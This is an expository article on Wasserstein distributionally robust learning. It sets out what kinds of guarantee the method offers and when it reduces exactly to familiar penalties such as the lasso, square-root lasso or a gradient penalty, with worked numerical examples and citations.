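# Does Wasserstein distributionally robust learning guarantee more than regularization?

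## What is being claimed, and what counts as a guarantee?

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning trains statistical and machine-learning models by choosing the model with the lowest average loss under the worst data distribution near the training sample. How near two distributions are depends on how much probability mass must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The method is part of distributionally robust optimization, which studies decisions made when the probabilities are not fully known.

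*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work followed Scarf and guarded against the set of all distributions with a given mean, variance or other moments. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include many that a decent amount of data would rule out. Researchers later turned to sets of adjustable size centred on the observed data, and the Wasserstein distance became a popular way to measure that size.

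Some people who work on Wasserstein distributionally robust learning say it yields a certificate, which is a proved limit on how badly a model can do if the data change. Others say it restates penalties that statisticians have used for decades, such as the lasso, and that the changes it can handle are too small to matter in practice.

### From the training sample to the worst case

Write $z=(x,y)$ for a data point with features $x$ and outcome $y$, $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, and $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss of that model on that point. An unknown source distribution $P_S$ produced the $n$ training points. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss on those points:

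$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;z_i).$$

The model that scores best on a sample usually does so partly by luck, so it tends to do worse on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. Regularization, the standard remedy, adds a penalty $\lambda R(\theta)$ to the training loss, where $R$ is typically a norm of the coefficients or its square, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The lasso, for example, penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This formulation does not involve any distribution other than that of the training data.

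The robust method does, and so it needs a distance between distributions. A transport plan $\pi$ records how much probability mass travels from each point to each other point in order to turn $P$ into $Q$. The type-$p$ Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points and $\pi$ ranges over all plans that start at $P$ and end at $Q$.

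Suppose $P$ puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while $Q$ puts half at 0 and half at 3. The optimal plan leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the other half from 1 to 3, a distance of 2. So $W_1=\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$ and $W_2=\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 4}\approx 1.41$. Moving the mass at 0 to 3 and the mass at 1 to 0 would also turn $P$ into $Q$, but the average distance would be 2, and the definition uses only the optimal plan.

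The choice of $p$ affects how much long moves count. For 100 equally weighted points on a line, shifting every point one unit to the right gives a distance of 1 for every $p$. Shifting only the rightmost point, by 100 units, also gives $W_1=1$, but $W_2=10$. As $p$ goes to infinity, Kuhn and colleagues explain, the distance depends only on the longest move, regardless of how much mass moves that far.

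The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of a centre, usually the training sample $\hat P_n$. Wasserstein robust learning then solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

The inner part is the worst-case loss of a given model. At $\rho=0$ the ball contains only the sample, so the problem is ERM. For positive $\rho$ the ball also contains distributions over points that nobody has observed. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, stress this feature when they compare Wasserstein balls with balls built on divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, which work well when the set of possible points stays fixed.

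Raw radii from different papers are not comparable, because papers define the distance differently. Sinha and colleagues typically use a squared distance as the cost and take no root, so their radius is in squared units. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, take the root but put a factor of ½ inside it. If every point moves 3 units in the same direction, the standard type-2 distance is 3, but the value is 9 under the first convention and about 2.12 under the second.

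The method is also trivially a form of regularization, in the sense that the worst-case loss equals the training loss plus a nonnegative quantity that depends on the model. Kuhn and colleagues call this quantity the "DRO regularizer", for distributionally robust optimization. Any robust problem of this kind is therefore ERM plus a penalty, though the penalty may depend on the data as well as on the coefficients. The dispute is substantive only if the penalty is one that people were already using.

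### What can shift

The target distribution $P_T$ is the one on which the model is used. It can differ from the source in several ways.

- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs alone. A clinic fits a diabetes model to students and then uses it in a retirement home. The ages differ, but the risk at any given age and weight stays the same.
- **Conditional shift** changes how the outcome depends on the inputs. Mortgage rates double, and the same house on the same street now sells for less.
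- **Class-proportion shift**, which many papers call label shift, changes how common each class is. Influenza explains more coughs in January than in July, though a patient with influenza looks much the same in either month.

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance of its center, whatever its kind. That distance depends on how the user chooses to measure the movement of a point. In classification, a common choice is to use the ordinary distance between features and assign an infinite distance to any change of label. Wu, Li and Mao (2022) define their ball this way in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and Sinha and colleagues do the same in their supervised experiments.

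If no mass can cross from one label to another, every distribution in the ball has exactly the same class proportions as its centre. If influenza rises from 5% to 20% of coughs, the new distribution therefore lies outside the ball at every radius. Even the source distribution lies outside a ball centred on the sample whenever their class proportions differ by chance.

Sinha and colleagues call their version a covariate-shift adversary, but the name can mislead. The adversary changes a point's features and keeps its label, so the relation between features and label can change. The retirement-home shift preserves that relation but raises the proportion of people with diabetes, so it also falls outside the ball. A finite transport cost for label changes would let the ball include such shifts, but someone would then have to decide how large a change in age and weight should count as equivalent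 to a changed diagnosis. A large radius does not make up for the wrong transport cost, because the cost determines which kinds of shift the ball can include.

### Three things called a guarantee

Papers on this subject use "guarantee" for at least three different statements.

**(a) Low loss on new data from the source.** This guarantee assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, $P_S$. With high probability over the draw of the training sample, the trained model's expected loss under $P_S$ is below some computable number. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish excess risk, which compares the trained model with the best model available under $P_S$, from out-of-sample disappointment, which compares the trained model's loss on new data with its loss on the training data. Neither is specific to robust learning. Azizian and colleagues note that, for plain ERM, classical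 theory already bounds the gap between the average training loss and the true expected loss at order $1/\sqrt n$. They want a stronger guarantee from the robust method, namely that with high probability its training objective is an upper bound on the true loss, with no added error term.

**(b) A certificate for every distribution in a ball.** This is an upper bound on a given model's expected loss that holds for all distributions in a stated set at once. Sinha and colleagues build theirs as follows. Let $c(z,z_i)$ be the cost of moving training point $z_i$ to $z$, fix a price $\gamma\ge 0$ per unit of cost, and define

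$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\sup_{z}\,\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\}.$$

This is the highest loss reachable from $z_i$, less the price of getting there. Now take any distribution $Q$ that some transport plan reaches from the sample at an average cost of at most $\rho$. Its expected loss equals the expected loss net of the price, plus the price paid. The net part is at most the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the training points, and the price paid is at most $\gamma\rho$. So

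$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

The argument so far is arithmetic about one sample and involves no probability. Sinha and colleagues move the centre of the ball from the sample to $P_S$ by adding an error term that shrinks as $n$ grows, and the bound then holds with high probability. The error term can be large for complicated models.

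**(c) Low excess loss on one particular target.** The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(\hat\theta;z)]-\min_\theta\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(\theta;z)],$$

the gap between the model trained on source data and the best model for the place where it ends up. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, adopt this as their measure and complain that earlier theory concentrated on (a) and (b). It is also the hardest of the three to get. They cite earlier work for the point that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, so a useful result of this kind must assume some knowledge of the shift, such as its size or direction.

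The three statements overlap but are not interchangeable. A certificate over the ball also caps the loss on new source data if the ball contains $P_S$, and the loss on the target if it contains $P_T$. But a cap on loss does not guarantee low excess loss. Suppose a certificate limits expected loss to 0.9 throughout the ball, the model's loss on the target is 0.5, and another model would have scored 0.1 there. The certificate holds, but the model's loss is 0.4 higher than the other model's. Conversely, if every model does badly on the target, a model can have small excess loss there even though no certificate can guarantee low loss.

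The sections below cover how robust training relates to familiar penalties, then the certificate, then performance on source data, and finally performance on a shifted target.

### Who holds which position

Sinha and colleagues state the certificate view most clearly. They have applications such as self-driving cars and tumour detection in mind, and they want systems to withstand changes including covariate shift, changes of domain and deliberate attacks. In such settings, they write, it is "irresponsible to deploy models whose robustness and failure modes we do not understand". Their training procedure perturbs each training point in the direction that most increases the model's loss, with a penalty for larger perturbations, and comes with the bound described above.

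They also limit their claim of guarantees to "small to moderate" robustness. If larger perturbations are permitted, finding the worst one is no longer an easy optimization problem, and the procedure becomes, by their own description, a heuristic like its rivals. They add that the full statistical bound may be too large for security-critical use. They therefore already concede, in the founding text of the certificate view, much of what a critic would say about large shifts.

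Kuhn and colleagues defend the approach on broader grounds. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, and a worst-case criterion reflects that preference. ERM treats the sample as the truth, whereas the robust method uses information about how far off the sample might be. But this argument concerns estimation error, and the survey's chapter on statistical guarantees accordingly covers guarantee (a). The chapter describes the statistical side of the field as underexplored and lists results on transfer from a source to a different target among the important topics it omits, though the survey cites seven papers that pursue such transfer results. Two leading defences of the method therefore offer different guarantees.

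Li and colleagues observe that most existing bounds of type (a) require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. They argue that this makes the method "a tool for mitigating overfitting" and not a way of handling shifts of any real size. Their point is a good one. If the theory sets $\rho=1/\sqrt n$, the radius is 0.1 with 100 training points and 0.001 with a million. Sampling error shrinks in this way, but collecting more data from one hospital does not reduce the difference between its scanners and another hospital's.

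However, the remark criticizes the theory, not the method. Li and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, and Azizian and colleagues provide one, with bounds that allow the radius to stay fixed as the sample grows. Li and colleagues then prove bounds of type (c) in which robust training does have a benefit.

For certain losses and costs, theorems show that the min-max problem equals ERM plus a familiar penalty. The blunter charge, that robust learning is just the lasso renamed, rests on these theorems. But many of the people who work on them see them as justifying regularization rather than debunking robustness. Wu and colleagues, who extend the equivalence to new losses and types of ball, present it as one of two "compelling explanations" for the method's success. Kuhn, who co-authored an earlier equivalence paper, treats the robust reading of common penalties in his survey as insight into why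 regularization works so well in practice.

Wherever the two problems are the same, it is fair to conclude both that the penalized model has whatever protection the ball provides and that the robust method offers nothing that users of the penalty lacked. Sinha and colleagues question how widely this applies, pointing out that the conversion to a penalized problem works only for a limited class of convex losses and transport costs. They designed their own procedure for smooth losses that need not be convex, including those of deep networks.

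## When is Wasserstein robust learning exactly a familiar penalty?

The simplest case is logistic regression with a type-1 ball, features that can take any value, and labels that cannot change. A model's worst-case loss then equals its average training loss plus the radius times a norm of its coefficients, so the robust method is ordinary penalized logistic regression. The proof is short, and most of the problems discussed later come from assumptions it uses.

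### Logistic loss and a type-1 ball

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model give each point a score $\theta^\top x$. The product $m=y\,\theta^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the score has the same sign as the label. The logistic loss is

$$L(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

The loss $L$ is close to zero for large positive margins. For a large negative margin $m$, it is almost exactly $-m$, so lowering the margin by one unit raises the loss by nearly one unit. The absolute value of the slope approaches 1 but never reaches it. The Lipschitz constant of $L$, the smallest upper bound on how much the loss changes per unit change in the margin, is therefore 1.

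Now choose a norm $\|\cdot\|$ to measure how far features move, and put an infinite price on changing a label. The dual norm of the coefficients,

$$\|\theta\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le 1}\theta^\top v,$$

is the largest change in the score that one unit of movement can produce. Take a diabetes model with coefficients 1.5 on age and 0.5 on weight, both in standard deviations. If distance means the largest change in any single feature, one unit of movement can raise age and weight by one each, and the score rises by 2. The dual norm is thus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is the lasso penalty. If distance is Euclidean, the dual norm is Euclidean too, and equals about 1.58 here.

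**The upper bound.** Take any distribution $Q$ in the ball and the cheapest plan $\pi$ that turns the sample into $Q$. The plan cannot change labels, so moving a point from $x$ to $x'$ changes its margin by at most $\|\theta\|_*\|x'-x\|$. The loss changes by no more than the margin does. Averaging over the plan gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(m_i)\ \le\ \|\theta\|_*\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x'-x\|\ \le\ \rho\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

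Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, prove a general version of this bound. It needs only a limit on how fast the loss can change as one moves away from the training points. It does not require unbounded features.

**The lower bound.** The adversary can come as close to this bound as it likes. Let $v$ be a direction of length one with $\theta^\top v=\|\theta\|_*$, and pick a large distance $t$. From each training point, take a share $\rho/t$ of its mass and move it $t$ units in the direction $-y_i v$. The cost is the share times the distance, which is $\rho$ whatever $t$ is. The margin of the moved mass falls by $t\|\theta\|_*$, and over long distances almost all of that fall turns into loss. The expected loss at point $i$ therefore rises by

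$$\frac{\rho}{t}\Big[L\big(m_i-t\|\theta\|_*\big)-L(m_i)\Big]\ \longrightarrow\ \rho\,\|\theta\|_*\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The two bounds meet, so

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(m_i)+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

Suppose that the average log loss is 0.30, the dual norm is 2 and the radius is 0.1. The worst-case loss is then $0.30+0.1\times 2=0.50$. To see how the adversary gets there, assume for simplicity that every training point has a loss of exactly 0.30, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.05. In each row below, the adversary uses the full radius of 0.1.

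| Distance moved | Share of mass moved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.356 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.398 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.486 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.499 |

The expected loss approaches 0.50 as the distance grows, but no distribution in the ball reaches that value, because the slope of the logistic loss is always below 1. Chu and colleagues note more generally that a worst-case distribution need not exist.

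The distributions that come close to the bound are also unrealistic. If patients have a mean age of 50 with a standard deviation of 15, one diabetic patient in a thousand in the last row is minus 1,450 years old. Shifting everybody by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the loss by only 0.056. Moving a tenth of the patients by a full standard deviation raises it by about 0.10, half of the penalty. The rest of the penalty covers patients increasingly unlike anyone a clinic could treat. The bound of 0.50 is correct, but it poorly describes what a plausible shift within the ball would do.

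None of this affects training. The formula holds for every $\theta$, so the same model minimizes both the worst-case loss and the penalized loss. For example, fitting a logistic regression with a lasso penalty of strength 0.1 also solves the robust problem with radius 0.1, provided that distance means the largest change in any single feature.

In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) show that classical regularized models are special cases of the robust method when the cost of changing the outcome goes to infinity. The transport cost on the features determines which penalty appears, and the radius determines its weight. The robust method therefore adds an interpretation, in which choosing a penalty amounts to making an assumption about how the features might move.

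One of the transport costs that Chu and colleagues cover for regression lets only certain features move, and the penalty then applies only to the coefficients of those features. If a clinic takes ages from birth certificates but asks patients to report their own weight, it might reasonably penalize only the coefficient on weight. The model's intercept is also not penalized, because moving the features does not change it.

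Wu and colleagues explain geometrically why only the dual norm matters. They prove that, for a linear score, the margin distributions an adversary can create by moving features within a ball of radius $\rho$ form exactly a one-dimensional Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho\|\theta\|_*$ around the training margins. In the running example, an adversary who moves features within a radius of 0.1 has the same power as one who moves margins directly within a radius of 0.2. The result holds for any number of features and every type $p$.

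### Squared loss and the square-root lasso

A type-1 ball is no use for squared error because it makes the worst-case loss infinite for every model with a nonzero coefficient. If the adversary moves a share $\rho/t$ of the mass by a distance $t$, the squared error of that mass grows roughly like $t^2\|\theta\|_*^2$, so the expected loss grows like $\rho\, t\,\|\theta\|_*^2$, which increases without bound as $t$ grows. A type-2 ball limits the average squared distance moved, which is enough to keep the worst case finite.

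With a type-2 ball, and outcomes that cannot change, the worst-case squared loss is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-\theta^\top x)^2\big]=\Big(\mathrm{RMSE}+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2,$$

where RMSE is the root mean squared error on the training sample. The upper bound works much as before. Root mean squares obey a triangle inequality (Minkowski's), so the RMSE under $Q$ is at most the RMSE on the sample plus the root mean square of the changes in error, and those changes contribute at most $\rho\|\theta\|_*$.

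To reach the bound, the adversary moves each whole training point in the direction that increases its error, by a distance proportional to its current error. Chu and colleagues use this construction for all types above 1. Suppose two training points have errors of 1 and 7, the dual norm is 2 and the radius is 0.5. The mean squared error is $(1+49)/2=25$, so the RMSE is 5. The adversary moves the points by 0.1 and 0.7, which uses the full radius because $\sqrt{(0.01+0.49)/2}=0.5$. The errors become 1.2 and 8.4, and the mean squared error rises to $(1.44+70.56)/2=36$, which equals the bound $(5+0.5\times2)^2$.

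So a worst-case distribution does exist here, and it is fairly ordinary. It is the training sample with every error enlarged by 20%, which doesn't require anyone's age to be minus 1,450 years.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) established this identity in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. Minimizing a square is the same as minimizing its root, so the robust model minimizes $\mathrm{RMSE}+\rho\|\theta\|_*$. When distance means the largest change in any one feature, this is the square-root lasso, which statisticians already used. Blanchet and colleagues limit the squared transport cost to $\delta$, so their penalty strength, $\lambda=\sqrt\delta$, equals the radius $\rho$ used here. For example, $\delta=0.25$ gives a strength of 0.5. They also use the identity to choose $\lambda$ from a desired confidence level, without cross-validation.

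The square-root lasso differs slightly from the lasso, which adds its penalty to the mean squared error itself. In the example, the worst-case loss expands to $25+10+1$, where 25 is the training loss, 10 is $2\rho\|\theta\|_*$ times the RMSE, and 1 is $\rho^2\|\theta\|_*^2$. The penalty on the mean squared error therefore depends on the model's fit as well as its coefficients.

The claim that robust regression is the lasso renamed is slightly wrong about the algebra, since robust regression gives the square-root lasso, but right about the models fitted to a single data set. The first-order conditions of the two problems show that a square-root lasso solution with strength $\lambda$ and a positive training RMSE also solves the lasso with strength $2\lambda\cdot\mathrm{RMSE}$. If that solution has an RMSE of 5, a strength of 0.5 in the square-root lasso corresponds to 5 in the lasso. The difference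 matters when someone has to choose the strength in advance. Chu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the right strength for the lasso depends on how noisy the data are, and that taking the root removes this dependence.

Chu and colleagues obtain an exact ridge regression penalty, the squared Euclidean norm, by using an unusual cost for moving a data point $z$ to $z'$, $\|z'-z\|_2\,\|z'+z\|_2$. Under this cost, reflecting a point through the origin to $-z$ has zero cost. The equivalence holds because this reflection leaves the point's squared error unchanged in a model without an intercept. It is hard to think of a deployment problem in which anyone would measure shift this way, and the equivalence alone does not make the corresponding set of distributions a sensible one to guard against.

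### From moving points to moving distributions

Researchers knew versions of these results well before anyone stated them in terms of distributions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret as apparently the first to notice the connection between robustness and regularization. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied least-squares regression in which an adversary can perturb the training data, with a cap on the total squared size of the perturbations. They showed that minimizing the worst-case error is a form of Tikhonov regularization, the family that includes ridge regression. Xu and co-authors later capped the perturbation of each feature separately and obtained the lasso.

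Xu, Caramanis and Mannor extended the idea to classification in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). A support vector machine uses the hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$, which is zero when the margin $m$ is above 1 and rises linearly as $m$ falls below 1. They linked the support vector machine's standard penalty to robustness against perturbations of the training points that are limited jointly, not separately for each point.

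In all of this early work, the adversary moves whole training points. A Wasserstein adversary can also split a point and move a small fraction of its mass far away. Blanchet and colleagues admit that the change "may appear cosmetic", but they argue that it gives a systematic way to choose the radius, because statistical theory describes how far a sample is likely to stray from its source distribution. The older formulation had no natural counterpart to this method.

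In the squared-loss example, moving from perturbed samples to distributions makes no real difference, because the worst distribution is itself a perturbed copy of the sample. The move does matter for logistic loss, where the bound depends on splitting points into ever smaller shares. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree when the data meet a condition on their spread, for regression, or their separation, for classification. When the condition fails, no efficient algorithm exists for the older problem, but the distributional version remains easy to solve. The move to distributions therefore brought a computational gain as well as a statistical one, even where it produced a familiar penalty.

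The same group had brought Wasserstein balls into supervised learning in an earlier paper on logistic regression, where the familiar penalized version was a special case. Their later paper covers a wide range of losses for linear models, as well as kernel methods, which fit nonlinear functions using similarities between data points. For neural networks, it gives only a penalized problem that approximates the robust one.

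### What the exact result requires of the loss

The lower bound for logistic loss requires that the adversary have a suitable place to move the training points. Chu and colleagues turn this into a precise condition for type-1 balls. From every training point, there must be a destination at least $\rho$ away where the average rise in loss per unit of distance is arbitrarily close to the Lipschitz constant. The distance $t$ must be at least $\rho$ because the adversary moves a share $\rho/t$ of the mass, which cannot exceed 1. The hinge loss, the logistic loss and several standard regression losses satisfy the condition at every radius. So does the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

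When the loss has a ceiling, robust learning does not match a norm penalty at every radius. Chu and colleagues use the example of a ramp loss that is 0 for scores below $-1$, is 1 for scores above 1, and rises linearly in between. Let the dual norm be 2 again, and suppose the sample is one point with a score of 0, so the loss is 0.5. Moving the point by one unit can change its score by 2, which would raise the loss by 1 if there were no ceiling. The worst-case loss is therefore $0.5+\rho$ until it reaches 1 at $\rho=0.5$, and it stays at 1 for larger radii.

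If the single point is instead at a score of $-3$, the ramp is flat there and the loss is 0. The adversary has to move the score two units before the loss starts to rise and four units to reach the top, so the best rate at which it can increase the loss is half what it was before. The worst-case loss is $0.5\rho$ until $\rho=2$, and 1 after that. The coefficients are the same in both cases, but the penalty differs by a factor of two. With a capped loss, no norm of the coefficients can give the right penalty on its own, because the penalty also depends on where the data lie.

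Bounded features cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, a single feature lies strictly between 0 and 1. With one training point at 0.3, the worst-case loss rises in proportion to the radius until the radius reaches 0.3, the distance from the point to 0, and then stops rising. Nearly all real features have limits of this kind, including ages, pixel intensities and blood pressures. The upper bound still holds for them, but the worst-case loss may be lower than the bound.

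A different obstacle appears when $p$ is greater than 1, because the adversary no longer gains by moving a small share of the mass very far. With a type-2 ball, it can move only a share $(\rho/t)^2$ of the mass by a distance $t$, and the resulting rise in logistic loss, at most $\rho^2\|\theta\|_*/t$, shrinks as $t$ grows. Moving all the mass a short distance raises the loss more. In the running example, where every training loss is 0.30, the worst case at radius 0.1 is about 0.36 for type 2 and 0.50 for type 1. The additive formula therefore overstates the type-2 penalty by a factor of more than three.

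Wu and colleagues show that, when $p>1$, the additive formula holds for only two shapes of convex loss of a linear score, a straight line and an absolute value. Each has the same steepness everywhere, so the adversary gains the same amount per unit of distance wherever it starts. The main practical case is least absolute deviation regression, which minimizes the average absolute error, and its penalty is the same for every $p$. Wu and colleagues let outcomes move as well as features, so their penalty is the dual norm of the whole vector $(1,-\theta)$.

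They also ask when the formula for squared loss generalizes, so that the worst case of a loss raised to the power $p$ is

$$\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell^p]\big)^{1/p}+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*\Big)^p.$$

If $\ell$ is convex, nonnegative and Lipschitz, and $p$ is a whole number above 1, only four shapes of $\ell$ work, up to a constant multiple: a ramp that is flat on the left and rises to the right, its mirror image, an absolute value with a flat stretch at the bottom (which may have zero width), and an absolute value plus a positive constant. The resulting losses include squared error and the squared hinge loss. Wu and colleagues call the theorem that rules out all other shapes an "impossibility" theorem.

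Neither formula covers the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which the classification method AdaBoost uses. Wu and colleagues handle it with a type-$\infty$ ball, in which no mass may move farther than $\rho$. The adversary lowers every margin by $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, which multiplies the average loss by $e^{\rho\|\theta\|_*}$. With a dual norm of 2 and a radius of 0.1, the loss rises by 22%. Taking the logarithm of the average loss turns this factor into the additive penalty $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, so the result is still familiar regularization, but on a logarithmic scale.

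### The 2025 characterization

These results leave open what happens when the loss depends on the data other than through a linear score. Huang, Li and Mao (2025) settle much of this question in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* by giving necessary and sufficient conditions.

For type 1 and a loss that is a convex function $f$ of the data point, the worst-case expected loss equals the average loss plus a constant times the radius, for every centre and every radius, if and only if $f$ is Lipschitz. The constant is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. For a linear model, this is the familiar dual norm times the steepest slope of the loss. For other models, it may never have been used as a penalty and may be hard to compute.

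For $p>1$ the answer is much stricter. A convex loss satisfies the additive formula for every centre and every radius only if it has the form

$$f(z)=\max_i\,\{c\,\beta_i^\top z+b_i\},\qquad \|\beta_i\|_*=1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

In other words, the loss must be a maximum of affine functions whose slopes all have the same dual norm. With two features and Euclidean distance, $\max(z_1,z_2)$ qualifies because the adversary can increase it at a rate of exactly 1 from any starting point. The loss $\max(z_1,2z_2)$ fails because one piece is twice as steep as the other, so the adversary's gain depends on which piece it starts from. The absolute error qualifies because its two pieces slope in opposite directions at the same rate. The logistic loss fails because its slope varies continuously between 0 and 1. For the formula with $p$-th powers, Huang and colleagues find the same family of functions,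 except that they may also have their negative values replaced by zero.

Type-1 balls agree with penalties so often because they let probability mass move very far. The extreme distributions in the table above make the formula exact for a wide class of losses. Someone who finds these distributions unreasonable can limit them by switching to a type-2 ball, but then the equivalence is no longer exact for logistic regression.

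Wu and colleagues proved that, for linear scores, an adversary in feature space has exactly the power of one who moves margins along a line. Huang and colleagues also consider whether this holds for classifiers with fixed labels and nonlinear scores. The adversary hurts a positive example by lowering its score and a negative one by raising it, so the score must be able to rise and fall at its maximum rate from every point. With Euclidean distance, only linear scores can do this. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, a few others can too, such as $x_1+\sin x_2$, where changing $x_1$ alone always moves the score at the maximum rate.

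Huang and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary when the quantity of interest is a quantile of the margin, or when the equivalence must hold for all monotone risk measures at once. They do not prove it for average loss alone, where the condition can fail while the penalty formula still holds. For example, the score $|x|$ on a single feature cannot fall below zero, so it does not satisfy the condition. With logistic loss and a type-1 ball, the worst-case average loss is still the training loss plus $\rho$, as long as the sample contains at least one negative example. This is because the adversary uses the entire budget on negative examples, whose loss keeps rising as $|x|$ grows.

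The other impossibility results have a similar limit. They concern equality for every centre and every radius, so a loss that fails in general may still satisfy the formula on a particular data set. The hinge loss is not on the list for type-2 balls with the additive penalty, since it is flat for margins above 1 and sloped below. But if every training margin is below 1, the adversary can lower all of them by $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, and the worst-case loss is exactly the average hinge loss plus $\rho\|\theta\|_*$. A single point with a margin well above 1, such as 3, is enough to break the equality at small radii. The theorems also do not rule out penalties of a different form, or approximate equivalence, which holds for many smooth losses when the radius is small.

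## Where does the equivalence fail, and what is left over?

The robust method is no longer a plain norm penalty when the loss is curved, the features are bounded, labels can change, or the loss is the classification error. In most of these cases, one can still write down what the adversary adds to the training loss. Often the added term is another regularizer, which anyone could have used without the adversary. In at least one case, it covers a kind of shift that no norm of the coefficients addresses.

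### Smooth losses and the gradient penalty

Take any loss that is smooth in the data, such as that of a neural network with smooth activations. An adversary with a small radius can do little better than push each training point in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the data point $z_i$ (not the parameters). Pushing that point a short distance $t_i$ raises its loss by about $g_i t_i$. A type-$p$ ball limits the average of $t_i^p$ to $\rho^p$, and Hölder's inequality then gives the largest possible average rise:

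$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_i)+\rho\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}+\text{remainder},\qquad q=\frac{p}{p-1}.$$

For type 2, the penalty is the radius times the root mean square of the gradient norms. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt derived this expansion for smooth losses in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (2017). In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2022), they extended it to losses with kinks and bounded the remainder.

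We can check this on the earlier squared-error example, which has errors of 1 and 7, a dual norm of 2 and a radius of 0.5. The gradient norms are 4 and 28. Their root mean square is 20, so the penalty is 10. The exact worst case was $25+10+1$, which leaves a remainder of 1.

For a linear score, each gradient is the coefficient vector times the slope of the loss at that point, so the penalty is the usual dual norm times a typical slope. In logistic regression, the slope is close to zero at points the model classifies confidently and correctly, so a model that fits well has a smaller penalty than one that fits poorly with coefficients of the same norm.

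The expansion treats the loss as linear around each training point, which is reasonable only when the points move a short distance. An example is the earlier logistic model, with a dual norm of 2 and a loss of 0.30 at every training point, but now with a type-2 ball.

| Radius | Training loss plus gradient penalty | With a curvature term added | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.352 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
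| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 1.202 | 1.277 |

The curvature term is $\rho^2/2$ times the average second derivative of the loss along the adversary's moves. In *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, Sauldubois (2026) proves an exact second-order expansion of this form. The proof assumes a distribution without point masses and, for an average loss, strong concavity in the data, so it doesn't directly cover logistic loss on a training sample. The same calculation still works in this simple example. In the paper's numerical illustration, the linear approximation deviates significantly once the radius passes 0.25, while the second-order one remains good. That threshold depends on the units and the function.

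Besides curvature, the remainder includes an error from training points near kinks in the loss, such as those created by a network's piecewise linear activations. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $\min(\theta z,1)$. If $\theta=2$, the loss rises with slope 2 until $z=0.5$ and is flat afterwards. Based on the gradient at $z=0.45$, moving a training point from there to $0.55$ should raise the loss by 0.2, but the loss rises by only 0.1. When the data have a bounded density around the kink, the share of points affected is roughly proportional to the radius $\rho$, and the error at each is at most proportional to $\rho$, so the total error is of order $\rho^2$.

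For types $p$ between 1 and 2, long moves make the remainder larger. It is in general of order $\rho^p$, compared with $\rho^2$ from type 2 upwards. Suppose that every training point is at zero, the loss is $z^p$, and $z$ cannot be negative. The gradient at zero is zero, so the penalty vanishes, but Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is $\rho^p$, which is about 0.03 when $p=1.5$ and the radius $\rho$ is 0.1.

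For finite $p$, their theorem also lets the radius shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so it has the limitation Li and colleagues criticized and does not cover a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows.

### How much retraining helps at a small radius

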